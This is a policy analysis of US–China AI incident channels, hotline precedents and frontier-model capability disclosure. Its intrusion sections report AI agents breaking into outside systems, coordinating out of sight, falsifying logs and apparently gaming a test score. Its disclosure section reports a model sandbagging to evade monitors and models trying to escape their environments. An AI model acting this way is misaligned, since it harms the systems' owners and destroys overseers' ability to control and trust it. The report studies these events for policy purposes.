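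Meyer warned in August that if the 2027 conference only starts new processes, members might have to wait until the next one, in 2032, to put the results into practice. A question about AI adopted in 2032 would first appear on returns due in April 2033. States can already add information voluntarily without waiting for a new question, and Russia says that its returns go beyond what the forms require. A few governments could describe their rules on design tools and DNA orders under Form E in April 2027, and others could copy the format if it proved useful.

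By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. None of it is binding unless they accept the whole report, and they have five days to settle the rest, at the working group's last session from 7 to 11 December 2026. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the conference that created the group, told delegates in August that if they failed to agree, the process might implode and they would be back where they were in 2021.

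## AI agents that broke into outside systems, and the US–China incident channel

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention report once a year on the previous year. That is much too slow for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. In the summer of 2026, agents built by the American company OpenAI broke into computers belonging to other organisations. Neither OpenAI nor any government had ordered this. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but they did not define what counts as an incident.

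### Two intrusions in the summer of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, somebody attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills.

OpenAI and METR, the testing organisation that had struggled to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, both published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that they also tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. As far as METR could tell, the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, which makes the attack closely related to reward hacking. This explanation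 is less certain than METR's figures, because METR called its investigation brief and the agents' purpose is harder to establish than the number of messages they sent.

The other, smaller intrusion happened first, on 18 June, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal for health-insurance figures. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and the company had found no evidence that individual patients' records were accessed. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

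These dates matter more for diplomacy than the damage, which seems to have been modest in Australia. The 1988 agreement on missile launches works because the state sending the notice knows about the launch before anyone else. But Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and for most of the summer nobody could have told the Australian government about the intrusion into its portal because nobody at OpenAI had noticed it.

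### Why a government might see an attack

Suppose an analyst in Beijing finds several hundred programs in a Chinese government health database. They are running in American data centres, they share what they find, and they have altered the logs. Nobody has asked for a ransom. This would look to her like the work of an intelligence service, and she would be unlikely to guess that the programs were trying to learn how someone in California scored a test.

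She would also have reasons to doubt the truth when she heard it. The American armed forces use models from the same industry, and governments have often blamed their own operations on hackers acting alone. An AI accident is an even more convenient excuse because there is no hacker to arrest. Each real accident makes that excuse slightly more believable when the next attacker uses it.

Christopher LaRoche made a similar point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he wrote that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

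Under international law, a private company's conduct generally counts as the state's only if the state directed or controlled it. UN members also accepted in 2015 that a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful acts against foreign networks. A government whose companies do not report their accidents will seldom know about them, so it can usually deny knowledge truthfully. But a victim may find it hard to believe that a major power did not know what one of its best-known companies was doing.

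Governments have put up with foreign hacking for decades, and no intrusion has yet started a war. An accidental intrusion by AI agents would be most dangerous if relations were already tense or if the agents reached critical systems, such as the networks that control a government's nuclear forces.

### Hotlines and contact points

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the best-known crisis line in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, the US government had needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The new line directly linked the two capitals by teleprinter rather than telephone, because written messages are harder to misunderstand.

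The link proved useful in 1967. On 8 June, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. American carriers launched aircraft to help. Soviet ships were shadowing the carriers, and their officers could have concluded that the United States was entering the war. President Lyndon Johnson sent a message over the hotline explaining the aircraft's purpose. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that he had passed it on to the Egyptian president. Nobody can know what Moscow would have done without the message, but it explained a movement that the Soviet navy could see, and the navy could check the explanation against what the aircraft did next.

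Johnson also knew why his aircraft were flying, but an American official who has to explain an AI agent's intrusion may have learned of it from the Chinese side only an hour earlier and may not yet know why it happened.

In June 2013, the United States and Russia set up three links for incidents involving computer networks. Their technical emergency teams would exchange information about malicious software, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry formal questions and notices, and a secure telephone line would connect a senior official in each capital. In October 2016, the Obama administration used the link between the centres to warn Russia about interference in the American presidential election, reportedly its first use for a serious cyber incident. Russia denied responsibility, and in December the United States expelled 35 Russian officials. The link worked for delivering an accusation,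 but this episode offers no evidence that it can help settle a dispute. Neither side is publicly known to have used it to admit an accident.

OSCE members adopted their first cyber CBMs in December 2013 and expanded the list to 16 in 2016. The measures include consultations to reduce the risk of misperception, and the OSCE regularly checks whether the national contact points answer. Russia and Ukraine are both members. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack on a satellite network cut off thousands of users in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and Western governments later attributed it to Russia. Like the Vienna Document, the measures failed because one side wanted to cause harm.

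The UN's worldwide directory of contact points opened in May 2024, and more than 110 states have joined. Each can name a diplomatic and a technical contact, and UNODA sends test messages to check whether they respond. There is good evidence that messages sent through the directory reach people, but very little public evidence that anyone has used it to calm a dispute, perhaps partly because governments keep such exchanges confidential. In the Australian case, a directory would not have helped before September, because the American government had apparently heard nothing it could pass on until then.

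China and the United States had tried a cyber hotline before. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to hold regular ministerial talks about cybercrime and to set up a hotline for resolving problems with requests. The talks lapsed within a few years.

### What the two governments announced in September

The new channel began with Trump and Xi's summit in Beijing in May 2026, after which their governments agreed to resume talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that concern had risen in both countries since April, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks.

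At talks with Chinese officials shortly before the September summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. The news site Arab48 reports that he mentioned two risks in particular, out-of-control agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

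After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own account. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose wording appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

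| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
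| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Does not mention this |

The two texts agree on nearly everything they cover, but they cover very little. Each has one sentence about the channel.

The difference in names could matter. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but it kept using "artificial intelligence". A channel for "AI incidents" would naturally include a patrol boat whose navigation software had failed, while one for "super intelligence incidents" might include only the most capable models. If a Chinese official wanted to discuss a stray boat and an American official did not, each could cite their own government's text.

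That boat might fall under a different channel anyway. The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, but it does not explain how this would relate to the AI channel. If a civilian company's agent entered a naval network, both channels would seem to apply, and deciding which one to use would delay the response.

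Trump set limits straight away, saying that the United States led by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Neither remark rules out a notification channel, since a state can report an accident without sharing technology or accepting outside authority, but both make American officials less likely to volunteer much detail.

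### Bessent's account and the November meeting

Bessent gave more detail in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list these areas of work, so they are better read as American hopes than as an agreed agenda.

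According to EconoTimes, he said each government would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. This is narrower than what he had discussed before the summit. It would cover an American company's agent that entered a Chinese database, but might not cover a criminal group in a third country that attacked both states with a freely available model.

The leaders met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI", in the words of the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told reporters that both leaders thought safeguards were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When asked what minimal safeguards would be, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký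 prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

It is unclear whether the two presidents' conversation about AI in November was the "next exchange" that both governments had promised. Two days before the meeting, they had not announced a separate date for the dialogue, and if officials held their own session, neither side appears to have publicised it. The only reported result on AI was the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. The two sides do not seem to have settled how the channel would work, since nobody announced a definition of an incident, a notification threshold or the names of the offices that would run it.

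Some specialists had expected little more. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work at the National Security Council, suggested that September's limited results might already be about as much as the relationship could bear. He told a panel that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and could serve as a confidence-building measure. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA she expected no breakthrough in November but that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

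American willingness to talk may depend on who is ahead in AI. In May, Bessent said he did not think there would be discussions with China on AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve the talks. If they are right, the channel is least secure when neither side is sure who is ahead, which is when both might need it most.

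Weak evidence suggests that the arrangement can survive some friction. On 16 November the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, and the summit went ahead three days later. But both leaders wanted that summit for reasons that had little to do with AI. China has also left a call unanswered before, after the 2023 balloon incident, and has suspended the maritime talks more than once.

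### What would count as an incident

A channel needs a notification threshold, the agreed level of seriousness at which a state must or should tell another about an event. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan also told VOA that he expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as a hospital having to close because an AI system accidentally attacked its network.

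If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, the intrusion would have met Triolo's trigger on 18 June but would probably never have met Chan's, because nobody has reported that it did physical or economic damage. So even well-informed people would disagree about whether to use the channel for the kind of event that made it seem urgent.

With a low threshold for notification, people would use the line regularly and know how it works, but there could be so many notices that duty officers stop reading them closely. A high threshold avoids this, but an agent that has entered a power company's network without causing harm may alarm the victim just as much as one that has cut off the power, since the victim does not know what will happen next. The other government may already have drawn its own conclusions about the intrusion by the time the damage meets the threshold.

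Sisson divides potential incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. A government is unlikely to announce its own attack, but it might use the channel to warn a rival about criminals attacking from its territory, or to ask whether an intrusion was an accident. Sisson also argues that the leaders of both countries should quickly learn of any incident that affects nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure.

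Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed graded levels of response instead of a fixed red line. Under a hypothetical scheme of this kind, technical staff might exchange a monthly list of agents that had tried and failed to enter foreign systems. If an agent got into a closed system, its government would notify the other within 24 hours of finding out. If a service stopped working, one government would telephone the other at once, and any incident involving nuclear forces would go to the two countries' leaders.

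Such a scale fits AI incidents better than a single red line, because a single line gives each government a reason to argue that its own accident fell just below it. If the line is published, an attacker can also see how far it can go. Graded levels would give the two sides routine matters to handle, and the annual reviews under the 1972 naval agreement suggest that routine work helps a channel survive years of poor relations.

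The scale is hard to apply because somebody has to place each incident on it, usually with poor information. The Hugging Face attack first appeared to be an intrusion by unknown people. It was identified as an AI incident a week after it ended, and the involvement of some 700 agents became known only after investigators had counted them. A government would have to send an early notice at a low level and raise the level later, which is embarrassing and can look dishonest to the recipient. The two sides could reduce the embarrassment by agreeing beforehand that first reports will often be wrong.

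### Who would know, and who would answer

A government has to find out about an incident before it can notify the other. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. These systems seem to be the most important missing part. In the Australian case, OpenAI took at least six weeks to notice the intrusion and then waited until 10 September to tell the victim's government, so even a perfect channel between governments would have carried no notice of it before then.

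A duty to report would shorten the second delay more than the first. A company can't report an intrusion it hasn't detected, so the duty would have to come with a requirement to monitor agents during training and testing, possibly with help from outside evaluators working in the laboratory. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, since a report may bring lawsuits, an official inquiry or a fall in the share price, and an American executive may not want Washington to pass the report to Beijing.

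American aviation regulators partly solved a similar problem by usually waiving penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential scheme within ten days. A comparable scheme for AI companies could waive fines for intrusions they report promptly and keep fines for intrusions they conceal. It would give a Chinese company less incentive to report if the company feared its government more than a fine. Neither the United States nor China could easily tell how well the other's scheme worked.

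Triolo thinks the channel would probably also require dedicated technical staff, who might work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. So far its chief spokesman has been a finance minister, which is understandable in a relationship built around trade, but a treasury is an unusual place to handle technical warnings. A warning about an agent could fail to reach the right people, as Norway's launch notice did in 1995, if it arrived at a foreign ministry on a Saturday night while engineers elsewhere were trying to work out who was in their network.

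The people at each end of the channel also need some authority. An engineer can say what an agent did but can't promise that her government wasn't involved, and a diplomat who makes that promise may not know whether it is true. A sensible minimum would be two contacts on each side, one technical and one political, as the UN directory already has.

### Keeping secrets while giving notice

Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in periods of high tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A notice about an agent reveals that a company's safeguards failed and something about what its models can do. A victim that confirms or disputes the notice also reveals how much its own monitoring can detect.

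The suspicion that a rival will exploit such information is reasonable. At an Asia Society event in July, Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, defended AI talks as a way for the United States to see China's successes and failures. Chow reports that she then asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a good argument for an American audience, but it would also give a Chinese official who read it good reason to keep notices as short as possible.

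Chan suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveals no sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. For an intrusion by an agent, a notice could contain:

- the times at which the activity began and ended;
- every system in the other country that the agent is known to have entered;
- whether any data left those systems, and where it is now;
- the name of somebody who can answer questions.

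None of this requires the company to describe the model or the technique. The victim needs to repair the weakness, but its engineers can usually find it once they know where and when to look. Leaving out the technique also prevents attackers from using the notice as instructions if it leaks.

### What a notice would be worth

A example with invented figures shows how such a channel could change a government's mind. Suppose a state discovers that someone in a rival country has entered one of its networks, and puts the chance that this was deliberate at 30%. The rival sends a notice after 80% of accidents, and after 20% of deliberate attacks to disguise them as accidents. Of 100 such intrusions, 70 would be accidents, 56 of them followed by a notice, and 30 would be attacks, six of them followed by a notice. Six of the 62 notices would therefore conceal an attack, so a notice lowers the chance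 that the intrusion was deliberate to about 10%.

The state receives no notice after the other 38 intrusions. Of these, 14 are accidents and 24 are attacks, so the absence of a notice raises the chance of an attack from 30% to about 63%. If notices were equally likely after accidents and attacks, the chance would stay at 30% whether or not the state received one.

A notice is useful only because of that difference, and attackers have an incentive to remove it. If they sent a notice after 60% of their attacks, a notice would lower the chance only to about 24%. The channel therefore stays useful only if an honest notice contains something the recipient can check and an attacker would rather not give.

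A complete list of the systems entered is more convincing than an accurate time of entry, because an attacker also knows when it broke in and can report that correctly. The victim can use the list to shut the intruder out, so an attacker who sends a true list loses its access, and one who leaves something out risks exposure if the victim's engineers find it. The victim can also check whether the activity stopped when the notice said it did. Soviet officers could similarly check Johnson's message about the carrier aircraft by watching what the aircraft did.

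In the illustration, the channel can also increase suspicion. Before it existed, a rival's silence was normal, so the victim could infer nothing from it. Once notices are expected, silence more than doubles the victim's suspicion of an attack, although nothing else about the intrusion has changed. A government that joins the channel and then fails to send a notice because its company is slow, its staff are asleep or its lawyers are cautious may be worse off than one that never joined.

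Silence is stronger evidence of a deliberate attack the longer it lasts. Companies may rarely know within a week of an intrusion what their agents have done. If only 5% of accidents and 1% of attacks led to a notice that quickly, a week's silence would raise the chance of a deliberate attack only from 30% to 31%. The 63% estimate would be justified only after the rival had had time to find out what happened. After the intrusion in Australia, that would have meant waiting for most of the summer, and few governments would wait that long during a crisis if the database were their own.

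A crisis also changes the state's initial estimate of the chance of an attack. If that estimate were already 60%, the same notice would lower it to about 27%, which many leaders would still find alarming, and silence would raise it to about 86%.

The two governments could use a short holding reply to limit the harm done when one of them is silent for innocent reasons. A state that discovered an intrusion would ask through the channel whether it was an accident. Within an hour or two, the other would confirm that it had received the question, say it was checking with its companies, and promise a full answer by a fixed time. An attacker could send the same reply to gain a day, so the victim should keep closing the breach while it waits.

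## Disclosing what the most capable models can do

A government that sends a holding reply then has to ask its companies what happened. It depends on the same companies for most of what it knows about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Cold War defence ministries ordered their own missiles and knew how far they flew. But AI companies develop their models mainly for paying customers, and officials may not examine one until shortly before its release.

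Even the companies that develop AI models don't know everything their models can do. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*, write that a model's abilities are not obvious when its training ends, and that developers often discover new ones only through later testing. A diplomat may therefore have to reassure a rival about a capability that the developer has only just discovered and the diplomat's own government doesn't know about.

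### Six measures, three years later

The proceedings come from a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California's Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants proposed six measures: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, content provenance, joint red-teaming and exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations.

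A government would use a hotline to tell another government who or what had caused an alarming event, and whether it was deliberate. Shoker and colleagues cite the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, while its crew relied on the most advanced air-defence system of the time. Investigators had to work out how the crew had misjudged the aircraft, so a caller that afternoon could have said little about the cause. The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026 but have not announced what it covers.

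Sharing incidents would let other governments learn how models fail and look for the same faults at home. The workshop could not settle which events would count as incidents, or why a company would report its own. California has since defined such incidents in law for its own purposes, and since January 2026 it has required large developers to report critical ones to a state emergency office, which has no duty to tell foreign governments. In November the state sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the allegation is correct, other governments learned of many of these incidents from a court case.

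The most widely adopted disclosure measure is the system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results. A foreign ministry can read one without access to the model, and the developer doesn't have to reveal how to build the model. But the ministry often can't check the results, because they may describe a version that the company never released. Shoker and colleagues add that rivals may have reasons to exaggerate or understate their models' abilities. Developers also revise their cards. In the log attached to GPT-6 Astra's card, OpenAI (2026) records that it corrected a set of medical test scores 19 days after release because someone had misconfigured the test.

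Content provenance means attaching a record of origin to a picture or recording, or hiding a watermark in it. It could help a government decide whether a video of a foreign president is real. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) found that watermarks became more common after seven companies promised the White House in July 2023 to develop them. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Both steps mainly protect the public. In a crisis, an attacker can strip out some image watermarks by compressing the file, or add one to a genuine recording to discredit it. The workshop suggested that a state could promise, alone if necessary, to attach provenance records to its own official messages, which would be more useful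 for diplomacy.

In red-teaming, people try to make a system misbehave to find its faults. If two countries did this together, each would see how the other's experts judge danger. According to OpenAI, companies have invited outsiders to test early versions of their models since GPT-4, and in 2024 the American AI Safety Institute obtained access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* notes that the institute was to work with its British counterpart on suggested safety improvements. The United States and Britain are friendly, however, and no joint test of a frontier model by the United States and China is publicly known.

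Rival companies have gone further than rival states. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published results from their own safety tests of each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that each company criticised the other's models on some points and praised them on others. This is good evidence that competitors can share evaluations without giving away their models. Sharing was easier for these companies than it would be for governments, because the models were already on sale and neither company feared an attack from the other.

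The workshop also proposed sharing datasets of requests that models should refuse, including ones about weapons. Export-control law limits how much of this material can cross a border, and the datasets can only cover dangers that are already known. Sharing tests creates another problem, because a model that has seen the questions in training will score higher than it should.

The measures that advanced most between 2023 and 2026 also served customers, regulators or a company's own engineers. Measures that require two rival governments to act together have hardly begun.

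### How OpenAI disclosed Astra's cyber capability

OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6 Astra is the best recent example of what a company can disclose and what a foreign government would learn from it. OpenAI has had a Preparedness Framework since December 2023. This policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

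On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The tests were only a few days old. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and said it would test the model with government agencies and safety organisations. On 18 August, it still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

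OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the firm conclusion on 1 September, two days before OpenAI began releasing the model. Other governments therefore had 27 days' warning of a possible danger but only two days' notice that OpenAI had confirmed it. Even 27 days is short by diplomatic standards, and OpenAI took longer than that to tell Australia about an intrusion by one of its models.

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data had included some of these flaws, so it built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and a well-defended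 operating system. It broke out of the browser's protected area and gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account.

These results are impressive, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the announcement describes success against one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to judge how far the results would generalise. It had some incentive to overstate them, since a fearsome model attracts attention, and a stronger incentive to understate them, since the designation required expensive safeguards and delays. The delays make the announcement more credible than a press release with no consequences for the company.

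Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model and found that it sometimes pursued targets outside its task, including in simulated attacks on software suppliers, even when the limits were explicit. This supports the general claim that Astra is capable of serious attacks, though the test did not repeat OpenAI's threshold assessment.

An analyst in Beijing could infer from this that an American company had a tool that can find unknown flaws in widely used kinds of software, and that American agencies were due to test it before its public release. The analyst could also infer that Chinese network defenders would not have the most advanced cyber functions, because OpenAI restricted them to selected testers. OpenAI also wrote that it had restarted a large training run for future models on 28 August, which implies that Astra would not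 be its best model for long. A month later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

She could not tell which browser and operating system the experts had broken, whether American intelligence agencies were using Astra, or how many unreported flaws someone now had on file. OpenAI said it was reporting the two flaws from the V8 test to the software's maintainers. Withholding the details was reasonable because those flaws would help an attacker, but she still lacked the answers that mattered most for China's security.

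She could have learned even less from a low score. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. Those conditions were artificial, and in ordinary alignment tests Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to break into the surrounding systems, Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Still, a developer that wanted to hide a capability could instruct or train a model to conceal it. Testers who see an attack succeed know that the model can carry it out, but they learn much less from a failed attack.

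### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Shoker and colleagues wanted joint testing to support system cards, because readers can't verify the cards on their own. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. These evaluators would see models during training and could talk to employees, whereas earlier testers had mostly received a nearly finished model.

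In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary. It does not require its signatories to tell foreign governments anything, and no Chinese company signed it.

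The seven companies' 2023 promises are the obvious precedent. A year later, MIT Technology Review found more red-teaming and watermarking but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University thought it unclear whether the companies would have taken the same steps without the promises.

Anthropic has made the faster start under the new accord. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have office space, company computers and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. They can publish without approval, and Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are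 built.

OpenAI's programme is broader but shallower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as participants. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people from Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training.

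Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to read its judgement with some care, but Apollo's published terms support the point about access to staff.

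OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It is right about the lack of standards. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled what evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should pay them.

The rules on publication matter most to a foreign reader. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's account of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. A reader in Beijing would at least know where information is missing, which most system cards don't show.

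Evaluators also have limited capacity. According to Mother Jones, METR and a colleague from another group spent six days on site after the Hugging Face attack and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered worse than a person's. The evaluators examine companies, and their job does not include counting a country's chips or finding out what its armed forces do with a model. A Chinese official might doubt whether American evaluators could publish something the American government wanted kept secret.

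### Acting early against a hidden lead

Uncertainty about a rival's models could have a worse result than wasted money. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that states would not wait passively while a rival built an AI far more capable than people. The rival might use the AI to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it, in which case everyone might suffer. Other states would therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeded.

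Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect sabotage to escalate. A state might first spy on a rival, then quietly corrupt its training runs, then attack the power supply or cooling of its data centres, and as a last resort bomb them. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Each side would hold back from a bid for dominance because it expected the other to sabotage the attempt.

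The nuclear analogy has attracted the most criticism. A government under nuclear attack will soon know it, but MAIM requires governments to attack based on a forecast. In a 2025 commentary for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that the comparison holds and saw a serious risk that attacks on AI projects would lead to wider conflict. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy questioned whether states could follow a rival's progress closely enough, or delay it for long by sabotage. Jason Ross Arnold described an observability problem, in which intelligence agencies might miss a breakthrough, or wrongly detect one and recommend an unnecessary attack.

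Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence can work without perfectly clear red lines. This is partly right, since nuclear powers have lived with ambiguity for decades, but that ambiguity is mostly about what would make a state retaliate. Arnold's objection is much harder to answer, because with AI it is also unclear whether the dangerous capability exists.

### Whether disclosure would calm the fear

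An example with invented figures shows when information would help. Suppose a rival's decisive lead would do a state 100 units of harm. Sabotage would succeed half the time, but each attempt would do the state 30 units of harm, mostly through the risk of war. If p is the chance that the lead is real, sabotage would prevent 0.5 × 100 × p units of harm on average, which exceeds 30 only if p is above 60%.

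In calm times the state puts p, the probability that its rival has a lead, at 20% and does nothing. If the rival then honestly discloses everything, there is an 80% chance that the state learns there is no lead and still does nothing, and a 20% chance that it learns the lead is real and attacks. Disclosure therefore raises the chance of an attack from zero to 20%. If the state had started at 70%, it would have attacked without disclosure, and full disclosure would prevent an attack in the 30% of cases where there was no lead.

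Disclosure tends to alarm rivals who are relaxed and reassure those who already suspect the worst. The second case is the stronger argument for building disclosure channels early, because a government close to attacking won't have time to design an inspection.

The example leaves out that disclosure can show restraint as well as strength, for instance by revealing that a company has paused a training run. Disclosure can also prompt a rival to improve its defences or ask for talks, both much cheaper than sabotage. Concern about Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, preceded the American and Chinese decision to resume talks on AI. In that case, news of a dangerous capability seems to have helped diplomacy.

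Astra offers similar but weaker evidence. The United States and China announced their incident channel 24 days after OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and no state is publicly known to have attacked a data centre in response. But this was an easy test because nobody claimed that Astra gave its owner a decisive advantage, and it would be much harder if a developer announced that a model could design its own successors without people.

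Secrecy would not remove the danger either. If a state hides a lead, employees, spies or journalists may reveal it at a worse moment, and the state's motive for hiding it may then seem obvious. A company that sells its models also can't hide what they can do for long. It can still keep secret how much more capable its internal models are, but an outside evaluator could help a rival estimate that gap.

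### What an inspector would carry away

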